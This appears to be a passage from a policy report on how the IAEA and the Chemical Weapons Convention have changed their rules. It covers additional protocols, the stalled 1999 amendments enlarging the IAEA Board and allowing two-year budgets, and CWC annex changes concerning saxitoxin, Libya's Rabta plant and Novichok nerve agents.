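A comprehensive safeguards agreement is better suited to checking the material a state has declared than to finding material it has kept secret. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text to deal with this problem. Each additional protocol is an agreement between the Agency and one state that gives inspectors more authority than that state's safeguards agreement does. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

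According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a state with a protocol must supply information on every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste. It must also report its trade in listed nuclear items and give inspectors "complementary access" to more places, including suspected nuclear facilities.

The Board wrote the standard text, but it cannot impose a protocol on a state. It approves each protocol individually, and the state then signs it and brings it into force, often after ratifying it at home. The dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) show that the time between signature and entry into force varies widely. The Holy See signed its protocol on 24 September 1998 and brought it into force the same day. The United States signed in June 1998 but did not bring its protocol into force until January 2009. Tunisia signed in May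 2005, and its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024.

By then the Board had approved protocols for 156 states, 155 had signed, and 143 had protocols in force. The IAEA counted 144 in force in June 2025. Guinea's and Somalia's protocols later entered into force, bringing the total to at least 146, or about three quarters of the states with safeguards agreements.

If the same 146 states had all been IAEA members and accepted an amendment, it would have passed the threshold of 122 and would now bind all 182 members. The protocol binds only the states that concluded one, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had none at the end of 2024. But the protocol began working as soon as the first state, Australia, brought it into force in December 1997. An amendment would have had to wait for two thirds of the members to accept it. A protocol can also bind a state outside the Agency, which an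 amendment to the Statute cannot.

Governments disagree about how voluntary additional protocols should remain. The European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement plus an additional protocol the current verification standard under the NPT. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil objects to making a voluntary measure the standard. South Africa wants every state to conclude a protocol but accepts that the choice is theirs. The draft final document of an NPT review conference likewise described concluding a protocol as a sovereign decision, and the protocol as a legal obligation once it is in force.

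Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force. It began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with other powers. In February 2021, after nearly three years of American sanctions, it stopped at the direction of its parliament.

When a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the Agency can reward it for accepting the wider checks by drawing a "broader conclusion", which covers undeclared as well as declared nuclear material. In June 2026, the European Union said that 75 states had this finding and that evaluations were continuing for another 63.

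### Revised texts and new working methods

The Board met the same limit when it tried to tighten an existing text. States with little or no nuclear material can attach a "small quantities protocol" to their safeguards agreements. The original version suspended a state's duty to give the Agency an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the Agency's right to carry out verification in that state. According to the IAEA, the Board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text.

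That decision did not change the protocols already in force. The Director General had to exchange letters with each state that held the old version, and each state could decline. Twenty years later, 86 states had the revised version in operation and 13 still had the original. The Agency no longer draws an annual safeguards conclusion for those 13, because without reports and inspections it has too little information. Losing the Agency's assurance that their nuclear material is in peaceful use puts some pressure on these states to accept the revised version, but their legal obligations have not changed.

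The Agency's staff have more freedom when they change only how they use the Agency's existing rights. In recent years they have been writing a separate inspection plan for each state. Analysts map the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, then estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more frequent and intensive checks. A project that began in 2019 made the method more consistent, and by mid-2025 the staff had used the refined method to write or update plans for 45 states.

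The Secretariat consulted 25 members of the Board about the new procedure but did not need new agreements, because the procedure left everyone's rights and obligations unchanged. It mainly changed what inspectors looked at and had little effect on the number of inspections. In almost all the states concerned, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

The Agency can also receive new tasks from the Security Council and its own Board. The Statute provides for work with the Council and requires the Agency to report to it on matters within the Council's competence. In a November 2025 resolution, the Board asked for reports on Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement and with Security Council provisions, including one that requires Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) responds to that request.

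The IAEA can be given a new task without getting the access it needs to carry it out. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that inspectors had been unable to enter the Iranian facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025 for almost a year. The agency therefore could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium or confirm that enrichment had stopped (IAEA, 2026).

### Nuclear security

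Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and plants against theft, sabotage and similar acts. The IAEA now helps states protect their own material, although Article III of the Statute does not list nuclear security among the Agency's functions. Article IX does require the Agency to protect material against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, but only material in its own possession.

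Members built up the Agency's nuclear security work through resolutions and voluntary funds. Since 2002 the Board has approved multi-year nuclear security plans, and governments have paid for much of the work through a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. The Agency uses the money to provide training, equipment and expert advice to states that ask for them. The Statute already allowed voluntary contributions and let the General Conference approve rules for accepting them. Nuclear security is now a regular part of the Agency's business. The IAEA (2025) lists a *Nuclear Security Report* among the documents for that year's General Conference, alongside the annual report and the budget.

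Voluntary funding makes it easier for the Agency to start work that some members would not want to pay for, but it leaves that work dependent on donors. Accepting training from the Agency also does not legally oblige a government to guard its reactors.

States created binding duties through a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which came into force in 1987. *Nuclear materials* (2016), a report in The News Nigeria, describes it as the only legally binding international undertaking on the subject. Its parties later amended it, and states were still ratifying the amendment in April 2016, with Cameroon and Pakistan among the latest. Using a separate treaty let states avoid amending the IAEA Statute, but each new duty still required national ratification.

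### Growth within one subject

These additions greatly changed what the Agency does, but they all concerned nuclear material, nuclear facilities or related activities, so its subject was still atomic energy, as in 1957. The NPT extended inspections to the declared material of many more states, and the additional protocols extended them to material that states might be hiding. The Agency already helped prevent military use by governments, and its nuclear security work added help with preventing theft and sabotage.

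Two phrases in the Statute might seem to allow for more. One is in the definition of "source material", the raw material of nuclear fuel. After naming uranium and thorium, Article XX adds "such other material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine", as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). On their own, these words set no limit, but, like the similar clause on special fissionable material, they could hardly cover something with no use in atomic energy.

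The other phrase is "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" in Article III.A.5. The same sentence limits requests from a single state to activities "in the field of atomic energy", but does not repeat those words for arrangements between states. A lawyer could argue that the drafters left them out on purpose, so that parties to a treaty on another subject could ask the Agency to apply safeguards to it.

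The rest of the Statute supports a narrower reading. Article II gives the Agency the objective of enlarging "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and the ordinary rules of interpretation require that purpose to be taken into account. An arrangement about nuclear trade or disarmament fits it easily. An arrangement about another subject would need either a very generous reading or an amendment, a choice that also matters for duties on AI. The NPT and the agreements under it do not settle whether the Statute covers such an arrangement, because their parties were asking the Agency to check nuclear material.

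## Why is the 1999 amendment enlarging the IAEA Board still not in force?

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference adopted a fourth amendment changing the composition of the Board of Governors. The slowest of the earlier three took a little over five years to enter into force. After 27 years, 70 governments had accepted this one at the last count, 52 fewer than it needs. Unlike the earlier amendments, it also cannot take effect until the Board and the General Conference approve a list that places every member in one of the Agency's eight areas, and they have never approved one.

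### Eight more seats and an area list

The adopted text, the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, with designated seats rising from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. It would also fix the number of designated seats for each area, which the present Statute does not do.

| Area | Designated seats | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
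| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 2 | 4 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 2 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | 3 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 2 |
| Far East | 3 | 1 |
| Shared by Western Europe, Eastern Europe, and the Middle East and South Asia | 0 | 2 |
| Shared by Latin America and Eastern Europe | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 25 |

The Board will be enlarged only when two thirds of all members have accepted the amendment and the General Conference has confirmed a list that allocates each member to an area. A new paragraph K contains the list requirement. The Board must adopt the list before the Conference confirms it, and each vote requires 90 per cent of those present and voting.

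The list is much easier to defeat than the amendment itself, which needed only two thirds of the votes in the General Conference. Four governors can block the list if all 35 vote, and 19 members can block it in the General Conference if all 182 vote. Fewer are enough when some members abstain or stay away.

Once the first list is in place, changing it requires the same majorities and consensus within every area affected. A single state could therefore indefinitely keep a country out of its area if the first list had put that country elsewhere.

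### How Israel's place became part of the bargain

The Statute names the eight areas but has no procedure for assigning members to them. In practice, the members from each area form a group, which chooses which states to admit and agrees whose turn it is to stand for an elected seat. A state that no group admits has no realistic way to win election to the Board, and Israel had long been in that position.

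From 1977 until the mid-1990s, members argued mainly about how many seats to add and where. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear research and financial contributions, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". Then, as Mayhew recounts, Israel's position became tied to the dispute over the number of seats. In 1996 the General Conference could not agree on a resolution about the area groups, so its President read out a statement saying that every member must belong to an area. The statement did not name Israel, but Iran and Pakistan objected that it amounted to a draft resolution Israel had proposed the year before. Morocco's ambassador replied that the African group had excluded South Africa under apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and recommended that Israel follow this example.

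In 1997 the Board's Canadian chairman, Peter Walker, combined the disputed issues in one package. It consisted of a 41-member Board, guidelines for choosing designated members, and a list assigning every member to an area by "geographic proximity", which would have put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. The parts would take effect only together. The African Group and Morocco proposed their own texts, and the General Conference endorsed none of the three.

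Japan's 1998 proposal postponed the argument by leaving out the list. Governments could start accepting the enlargement at once, and the Board and the General Conference would settle the list later by a two-thirds majority in each body. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, called this a good basis for negotiation but asked for seven new seats rather than six, and for each area to have the right to decide who joined it. A second letter that July stated more bluntly that the Arab Group could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East".

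Miroslav Gregoric of Slovenia, who chaired the Board in 1999, sought wording that the Arab states could accept. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), the Board's report on the negotiations, reproduces the letters. In May he suggested raising the majority required for the list from two thirds to 90 per cent, and he attached a note explaining that four votes would block a list in the Board and about ten would block it in the General Conference. Every government therefore knew that it was agreeing to give a small group a veto. Syria complained that such a majority had no precedent in international forums.

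Gregoric also dropped a protection for the states on the list. Under Japan's text, nobody could move a member to another area without that member's consent. The version Slovenia formally submitted on 25 June instead required consensus within any area affected by a change. Israel told Gregoric it considered Japan's wording the fairest but would accept his. The Arab ambassadors also accepted his wording, though two recorded reservations, on condition that the Board grew by at least seven seats.

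The Middle East and South Asia group also wanted an assurance that Israel would join it only after a successful end to the peace process. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999) records the Board's debate on this request that September. Syria wanted the Board's report to mention the condition. Israel's ambassador answered that the agreement was fragile and that Israel would have to reconsider its position if others added qualifications. Australia's governor thought the addition unnecessary, because an unhappy group could refuse its agreement and prevent a 90 per cent majority. The Board attached the group's letter instead. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Sudan were then on the Board, so Arab governors alone had enough votes to block a list there.

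Governments were still divided over the number of seats. Russia wanted no more than six extra, arguing that a compact Board works better. Canada preferred to add two or three, and the European Union saw no compelling reason to add any, though both would accept six as part of a package. China favoured seven, the Arab and African groups wanted at least seven, and the Middle East and South Asia group wanted eight. The US governor denied that a larger Board would be more democratic and called American consent a "reluctant political compromise". He said part of the motive was to obtain justice for one member (evidently Israel) that had consistently been denied a place on the Board.

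The Board could not agree on a number and left the choice to the General Conference, where the European Union moved from supporting six new seats to supporting eight. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999), the Conference then adopted the amendment without a vote, but Iran, Iraq and Syria refused to join the consensus on paragraph K. Iran's delegate warned that if members failed to approve the list, "the whole process of the Board's expansion would be blocked". Syria proposed separating the list from the enlargement, but the Conference did not change the text. Latin American governments said the new seats fell short of their expectations, and Chile deplored the lack of transparency. By contrast, the Moroccan delegate who had chaired the committee stage spoke of "the resolution of the long-standing problem" of Article VI.

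### Seventy acceptances

The Director General reports on acceptances every two years. The latest report, the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), lists 68 acceptances with their dates, up to 12 June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger on 15 December 2025 and Senegal on 8 April 2026, and had no later entries at the start of June 2026.

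| Period | New acceptances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2004 | 41 | 41 |
| January 2005 to August 2014 | 19 | 60 |
| September 2014 to May 2018 | 0 | 60 |
| June 2018 to June 2023 | 3 | 63 |
| July 2023 to April 2026 | 7 | 70 |

Most of the acceptances came early, but even the early pace was slow for an IAEA amendment. Eight governments accepted the amendment in its first year. Almost five times as many had accepted the 1961 amendment after about the same time, though the Agency had far fewer members then. From 2005 the pace fell to about two a year, and no government accepted between Colombia in August 2014 and San Marino in June 2018. The pace has recovered slightly since the middle of 2023.

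Meanwhile, the number of acceptances required has risen with the Agency's membership. Mayhew gives it as 96 in August 2007, when 47 governments had accepted, so the amendment was 49 short. By June 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed and was 52 short. Two more governments have since accepted, but two new members have raised the requirement to 122, so the gap is still 52. At the average pace since August 2007, a little over one acceptance a year, the amendment will need more than forty years to reach 122. At the pace since July 2023, it would need about twenty. Both estimates assume that no new state joins.

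All 27 members of the European Union have accepted the amendment, most recently Belgium in 2022, although the Union saw no need for a larger Board. Only ten African states have accepted it, even though the African Group had insisted on at least seven new seats. Egypt and Kuwait, whose ambassadors signed the African and Arab letters demanding those seats, have not accepted it. Mayhew concludes that developing countries have mostly pressed for enlargement and developed countries have resisted or slowed it. That describes the negotiations well, but the pattern of acceptances is nearly the opposite. That pattern may be starting to change, since four of the seven latest acceptances came from Namibia, Burkina Faso, Niger and Senegal.

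The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment, and neither have Australia, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. None of the first four seems to have said publicly why, so the best available evidence is what their governors told the Board in 1999. Russia wanted at most six new seats, but the amendment would add eight. The United States agreed reluctantly. In a later debate it defended the 1999 resolution as "the appropriate process" for changing the Board, but it has not completed that process itself. An American president has a further reason to wait, because the Senate might refuse. It is harder to explain why China and India have not accepted, because both supported enlargement.

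### Members without an area

By 2023, 17 members belonged to no area group, and diplomats call them "arealess" states. Besides Israel, they were five Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan), Bahrain, Nepal, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and six Pacific island states. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) says that these states cannot compete on equal terms for Board seats, nominate candidates to lead the Board or the General Conference, or join the regional consultations in which members settle much of the Agency's business.

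Kazakhstan led the campaign to change this. In 2021 it told a committee of the General Conference that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. In August 2023 it circulated a list of the 17, and in September it brought a resolution to the General Conference. The IAEA's *Supplementary item for inclusion in the provisional agenda* (2024) reproduces the resolution, which encourages the groups to be flexible about new members and calls on every state to accept the 1999 amendment. The Conference adopted the resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions.

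States were much readier to vote for the resolution than to accept the amendment. The resolution's 56 co-sponsors included China and the United States, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). Only 64 states had accepted the amendment by then, so at least 35 of the 99 that voted for the resolution were urging other governments to accept an amendment they had not accepted themselves.

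The two votes against would not have been enough to block an area list. But the resolution did not assign any country to an area, and a list that did so would give more governments a reason to object. With 101 members voting yes or no, as in 2023, eleven opponents could defeat it.

The resolution welcomed a Group of Friends of Arealess States, which has tried to place those states in areas. One of its informal papers proposed an area for each of the 17 states. It put Israel in Western Europe, which would avoid the Arab objection of 1998. Iran had hinted at something similar in 1999, when its delegate told the Board that a country thinking of joining the European Union should easily find a group that would welcome it. Another paper suggested that a group that left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats, once, to an arealess state. Mayhew reports that neither idea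 won much support. When he asked governments whether a draft of the full list existed, some said that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several.

Kazakhstan got into a group by threatening a contested election. It had been asking to join the Far East group since 2009, and by June 2025 it had written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025), it complained that South Korea had twice promised support at presidential level and had not followed through. The second promise was conditional on Kazakhstan's entry not affecting South Korea's own status on the Board. The worry is understandable, since each new member of a group means more states waiting for the same seats, and even the amended Statute would give the Far East only one elected seat.

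Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand against the Philippines for the Far East's seat. Diplomats reached a deal under which the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan if no member objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines took the seat (IAEA 2025), and on 21 November the Board heard that Kazakhstan had joined the group. The Kazakh government then listed the group's eight members, and Kyrgyzstan was not among them.

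Area groups have admitted five of the 17 states since 2023: Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts to Promote the Principle*. Twelve remain, the same number Mayhew gives for September 2026. Only three of them, Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, have accepted the 1999 amendment. The other nine have not, although it would guarantee them a place in an area if it took effect.

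None of the five admissions required an amendment. They leave whoever drafts the list with fewer states that are hard to place, but they also give the admitted states less reason to press for it. Kazakhstan says it will keep pressing, and it raised the matter at the Board again in early 2026, when other members also called for the amendment to take effect quickly.

### The budget amendment adopted the same day

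Earlier in the same meeting on 1 October 1999, the General Conference adopted an amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute that would let the Agency budget for two years at a time instead of one. This amendment has no area list or other extra condition, and no delegate spoke against it before its adoption. If the quarrel over Israel and the Board's size were the main reason governments have not accepted the Board amendment, many more of them should have accepted the budget amendment.

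The 1999 amendment to Article XIV.A, which would allow two-year budgets, has done slightly worse than the Board amendment. The IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) lists 62 acceptances, 60 short of the 122 needed, and records none in the previous year. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* still showed Namibia's acceptance of November 2023 as the latest. The Director General has pointed out that, with money tight, preparing a budget every year takes staff time that the Agency and its members could use for other work. Every year since 2005, the General Conference has urged governments to accept the amendment, in almost identical words each time.

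Acceptances of the two amendments slowed together. By the end of 2004, governments had deposited 37 of the 62 budget acceptances and 41 of the 70 Board acceptances. Of the 56 states that have accepted both amendments, 51 deposited their two acceptances on the same day. Most governments therefore handled the amendments as one piece of paperwork, and usually accepted either both or neither.

Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria have accepted the amendment allowing two-year budgets but not the Board amendment. Fourteen states, including Israel, Morocco and Ethiopia, have accepted the Board amendment but not the budget amendment. Iran accepted the budget amendment in October 2001 and Syria in February 2010, so both were able to complete the procedure. They probably haven't accepted the Board amendment because of their objections to paragraph K.

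The comparison is imperfect because so many governments handled the amendments together. A government that disliked the larger Board may have set aside the whole package, including the budget amendment, over a dispute unrelated to budgets. Two-year budgets also offer a government even less than a larger Board does. Still, about 120 governments have not accepted the budget amendment, which hardly anyone opposes, and for most of them neglect is a simpler explanation than hostility.

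### What is holding the amendment back

Growth in membership explains half of the shortfall. If the requirement had stayed at its 2007 level of 96, the Board amendment would still be 26 acceptances short, which is half of today's gap.

The amendment has no deadline, so a government loses nothing by putting off acceptance for another year. This explains little of the delay by itself, since the three earlier amendments had no deadline either and all entered into force.

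A better explanation is that states have little to gain, though this fits some states better than others. The United States, Russia, China and India can count on designated seats whether the Board has 35 members or 43. But so can Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and all four had accepted the amendment by May 2001. States without a permanent place would gain only slightly. If 40 members of an area take turns in five elected seats with two-year terms, each waits about 16 years between turns. A sixth seat would cut the wait to about 13 years, which is too small a change to persuade many ministers to find time in parliament. The twelve states that belong to no area would benefit more, but most are small, several have tiny foreign ministries, and the amendment would still need dozens of other governments to act.

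The area list further weakens the incentive to accept the amendment, because acceptance brings no one a seat until members agree on the list. Members also have little reason to fight over the list while the amendment is 52 acceptances short. The budget amendment's record suggests that most of those acceptances would be missing even without paragraph K. But the list would remain an obstacle even if 52 more governments accepted tomorrow. The Board would still have 35 seats, and members would have to settle where Israel belongs in a vote that a handful of governors could block.

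Some members now say that the amendment is out of date because it allocates seats for the Agency's 1999 membership. That complaint came well after acceptances slowed, so it cannot be the cause, but it may discourage governments that have yet to act. Since 2015 Iran has criticised the Board for its "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" and called for a complete overhaul. Most arealess states would rather bring the existing amendment into force than reopen a negotiation that took more than twenty years. The 70 governments that accepted the 1999 amendment consented only to that wording, so even deleting paragraph K would mean asking all of them, and at least 52 others, to accept another amendment.

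## How has the Chemical Weapons Convention been updated without an amendment?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have never adopted an amendment. No Amendment Conference appears to have met, and no party seems to have formally asked for one. The OPCW's consolidated text of the Convention begins with a list of every change to the text signed in 1993. Apart from corrections to the six language versions, the only changes are to the annexes and took effect in 1999, 2005 and 2020, so all 24 articles keep their original wording.

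The parties have changed how the Convention works by using its simplified procedure to relax a rule on shipping a toxin, give Libya time to convert a weapons plant, and put new nerve agents under inspection. They have also taken decisions by majority vote in the Conference of the States Parties. Opponents of two of those decisions, from 2018 and 2021, say the majority went beyond what the Convention allows.

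### How an annex change works

The annexes are much longer than the articles and just as binding. The Annex on Chemicals contains the three schedules, the Verification Annex sets out the rules on declarations and inspections, and the Confidentiality Annex protects what inspectors learn. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV govern changes to the annexes (the US government reprints them in *Article XV Amendments*).

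Any party can send a proposed change to the Director-General, who passes it on to all other parties and has 60 days to evaluate its possible consequences for the Convention. The Executive Council of 41 governments must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The recommendation becomes the decision unless a party objects within the next 90 days.

A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, which decides it "as a matter of substance". Leanne Quinn (2021) explains in *OPCW*, a summary of that year's Conference, that the Conference first looks for consensus on such matters. If a member asks for a vote, the chair must delay it by 24 hours and use the time for consultations. Two thirds of those present and voting can then adopt the decision.

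An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period. No government has to ratify it. If every step takes its full time and nobody objects, the whole procedure lasts 360 days.

An objecting government can therefore delay an annex change but cannot veto it. A government that stays silent during the 90 days counts as consenting. If the Council rejects a change, one party's objection to the rejection is still enough to bring the proposal before the Conference.

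The procedure cannot be used to change the articles, which contain the basic prohibitions, the definitions, the list of permitted purposes and the powers of the OPCW's governing bodies. It also cannot be used to change Part X of the Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections, or the definitions that relate only to them. One party can demand these inspections at short notice anywhere on another's territory. Two sections of the Confidentiality Annex are also excluded, one on the general principles for handling confidential information and the other on protecting sensitive sites during inspections. A party worried about its military or commercial secrets can therefore be sure that these rules can change only by a full amendment.

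All changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through the simplified procedure, however political they are. To use that procedure, a change elsewhere in the annexes must relate "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". The Council examines whether a proposal qualifies, and if a party objects, the Conference settles that question too. Two thirds of those voting can therefore decide what counts as technical, which would matter if anyone tried to add a duty on AI in this way.

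### Saxitoxin and shellfish, 1998 to 1999

The first annex change concerned saxitoxin, a poison that shellfish accumulate during the algal blooms known as red tides. It is on Schedule 1, the strictest of the three lists. By 1998, more than 30 countries were testing shellfish for this kind of poisoning, and their laboratories needed tiny amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the tests. But the Verification Annex required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical to another country.

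OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that under the 30-day rule, deliveries that had once taken days could take up to six or eight weeks. Red tides were unpredictable, so a laboratory could run out of the toxin just when it needed to test. One supplier shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms, and the quantities used in monitoring were far below a lethal dose for one person. Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the rule "puts at risk human lives".

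Canada proposed an exception under which the parties would only have to give notice by the time of the transfer, for transfers of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes. The Council recommended the change on 15 January 1999, nobody objected, and it came into force on 31 October. It needed a correction the following March.

Laboratories did not have to wait that long. In October 1998, the Executive Council adopted an "interim practical guideline" on saxitoxin transfers for 270 days and later extended it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999). In effect, the Council was easing a binding rule before the parties had approved the change. That would have been hard to defend if anyone had contested it, but the quantities were harmless and the need was obvious.

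A related proposal failed. The Convention forbids a state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical from passing it on to a third state. This ban probably helps to explain another problem the seminar had heard about. Supplies of a radioactive form of saxitoxin had stopped except in countries able to purify it themselves, and some research into antidotes had halted completely. In November 1998 Canada and the United Kingdom proposed changing the ban on retransfers for saxitoxin, but they withdrew the proposal when the Council failed to reach consensus in February 1999.

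The sponsors could have kept their proposal instead of withdrawing it. The Council can take decisions by two thirds of its members, and if it had recommended rejection, the sponsors could still have objected and taken the matter to the Conference. Their withdrawal suggests that governments at the time treated consensus as a requirement, although the Convention does not require it.

No state had to ratify the successful change, but some parliaments still had to amend national law. Many of the Convention's rules apply to companies and laboratories through national law, which does not change automatically when an annex does. The OPCW (2000) reported that a number of parties were amending their legislation to match the new rule. Finland was the first to notify the Secretariat that it had done so, and had timed its law to take effect on the same day as the change.

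### A new deadline for Libya, 2004 to 2005

The Convention lets a state convert a former chemical weapons factory to peaceful use instead of destroying it, if the OPCW approves. The Verification Annex originally required states to complete every conversion within six years of the Convention's entry into force, by April 2003. That deadline had already passed when Libya joined in early 2004, shortly after renouncing its weapons programmes.

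Libya wanted to use its plant at Rabta to make cheap medicines for HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The existing rule would have required Libya to raze the buildings and destroy all the equipment, according to UPI's *U.S. backs Libya on WMD law change* (2004). The United States backed a change. According to a July 2004 cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, American, British, Italian and Libyan diplomats met a large proportion of the Council's members, individually or in small groups, to win their support.

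The text they proposed added a paragraph, 72bis, for any state that joins after the original deadline, and it does not name Libya. Under the wording the OPCW reproduced, the Council sets a date by which such a state must ask to convert a plant, and the Conference sets the earliest practicable deadline for finishing the work. That deadline can be no later than six years after the Convention enters into force for that state.

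The Council recommended the change unanimously in October 2004. Eric Javits, the American ambassador to the OPCW, wrote in a leaked cable that month (*Cablegate*) that a handful of governments, most notably Russia, held out until late in the session. India and Pakistan had concerns about the recommendation's format and scope. Germany supported the substance but warned that it might have to object anyway. The 90-day period for objections included the Christmas holidays, so the German parliament might not have time to consider the change, and only an objection would have given it more.

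Germany's difficulty shows how the simplified procedure puts time pressure on legislatures. A parliament has 90 days to act, whereas the amendment rules set no deadline. If it misses the 90 days, the change can bind the country without parliament's approval.

Nobody objected by the deadline in mid-January 2005, and the United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements* gives 31 January as the date of entry into force. The Council must therefore have recommended a much shorter wait than the usual 180 days. The Conference had to approve Libya's own request for Rabta in a separate decision.

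A government could have objected that a deadline for getting rid of weapons factories was not a technical matter. None pressed that objection, probably because the change rewarded a state for disarming and placed no burden on the others.

### Nerve agents after Salisbury, 2018 to 2020

The schedules did not change for more than twenty years. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War. None of the schedules listed it. Alexander Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, gives the fullest account of what followed at the OPCW, where he was then a policy officer. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into reports of such agents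 in 2011 but found nothing to confirm them.

Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, and Russia rejected the accusation. OPCW experts took their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed that the substance was the one Britain had identified. In April, Guatemala asked whether the case might call for an annex change, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft one. But only a party can propose a change, and at first no party did. On 30 June, a second poisoning with the same substance led to a death in the nearby town of Amesbury.

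The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 to add two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The Director-General completed the evaluation on the 59th of the 60 days allowed, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, the last of its 90 days. The Council decided by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself from the decision but not blocking it.

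By then Russia had submitted a rival proposal, on 30 November, that combined five groups of chemicals in one package. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, told the Council that Russia had itself helped initiate the work on adding to the schedules. The British diplomat Nicola Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the UK*, replied that the first two Russian groups covered only a small subset of the chemicals in the joint proposal. She did not object to including them, but warned that their narrow definitions could create loopholes. The Secretariat found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Mainly for that reason, the Council voted on 25 February to reject all five, since they had been proposed as a package.

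On 9 April 2019 Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal, and on the same day Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals therefore had to go to the Conference in November. Russia's foreign ministry called the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of the chemicals in it "theoretical", according to Arms Control Today. Peter Wilson, the British ambassador, called Russia's objection a "cynical attempt" to undermine the OPCW.

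The two sides exchanged diplomatic notes over the summer. Russia modified its proposal and suggested ways to merge the proposals into a single text, but the two sides could not agree on one. On 27 November 2019, the Conference instead adopted the joint proposal and the modified Russian proposal together, by consensus. The Secretariat combined the texts afterwards.

The voting rule probably helped, because Russia alone could not have blocked a joint proposal that needed only two thirds of the votes. The sponsors could have tried to win such a vote and reject the Russian list, but the decision on which chemicals to watch most closely would then have been divided. Adopting both texts put some of the chemicals Russia had proposed on the schedule and gave the sponsors a unanimous decision.

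The annex changes came into force for all parties on 7 June 2020. Kelle gives 20 June, but OPCW guidance (2020) confirms the earlier date. The joint proposal had taken 600 days. Without Russia's objection, it would have passed in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect that October, so the objection delayed the changes by about eight months.

OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) points out that no party had to ratify the changes. Yet the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says they entered into force on 5 February 2021 for Canada, which had co-sponsored the joint proposal. The eight-month difference probably reflects changes to Canadian law, as with saxitoxin, since the Convention makes no exception for a party that needs more time.

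| Proposed annex change | Sponsors | Executive Council | Objection | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster transfers of small amounts of saxitoxin | Canada | Recommended January 1999 | None | 31 October 1999 |
| Retransfers of saxitoxin | Canada, United Kingdom | No consensus | | Withdrawn February 1999 |
| Conversion deadline for states that join late | Libya, with American, British and Italian support | Recommended October 2004 | None | 31 January 2005 |
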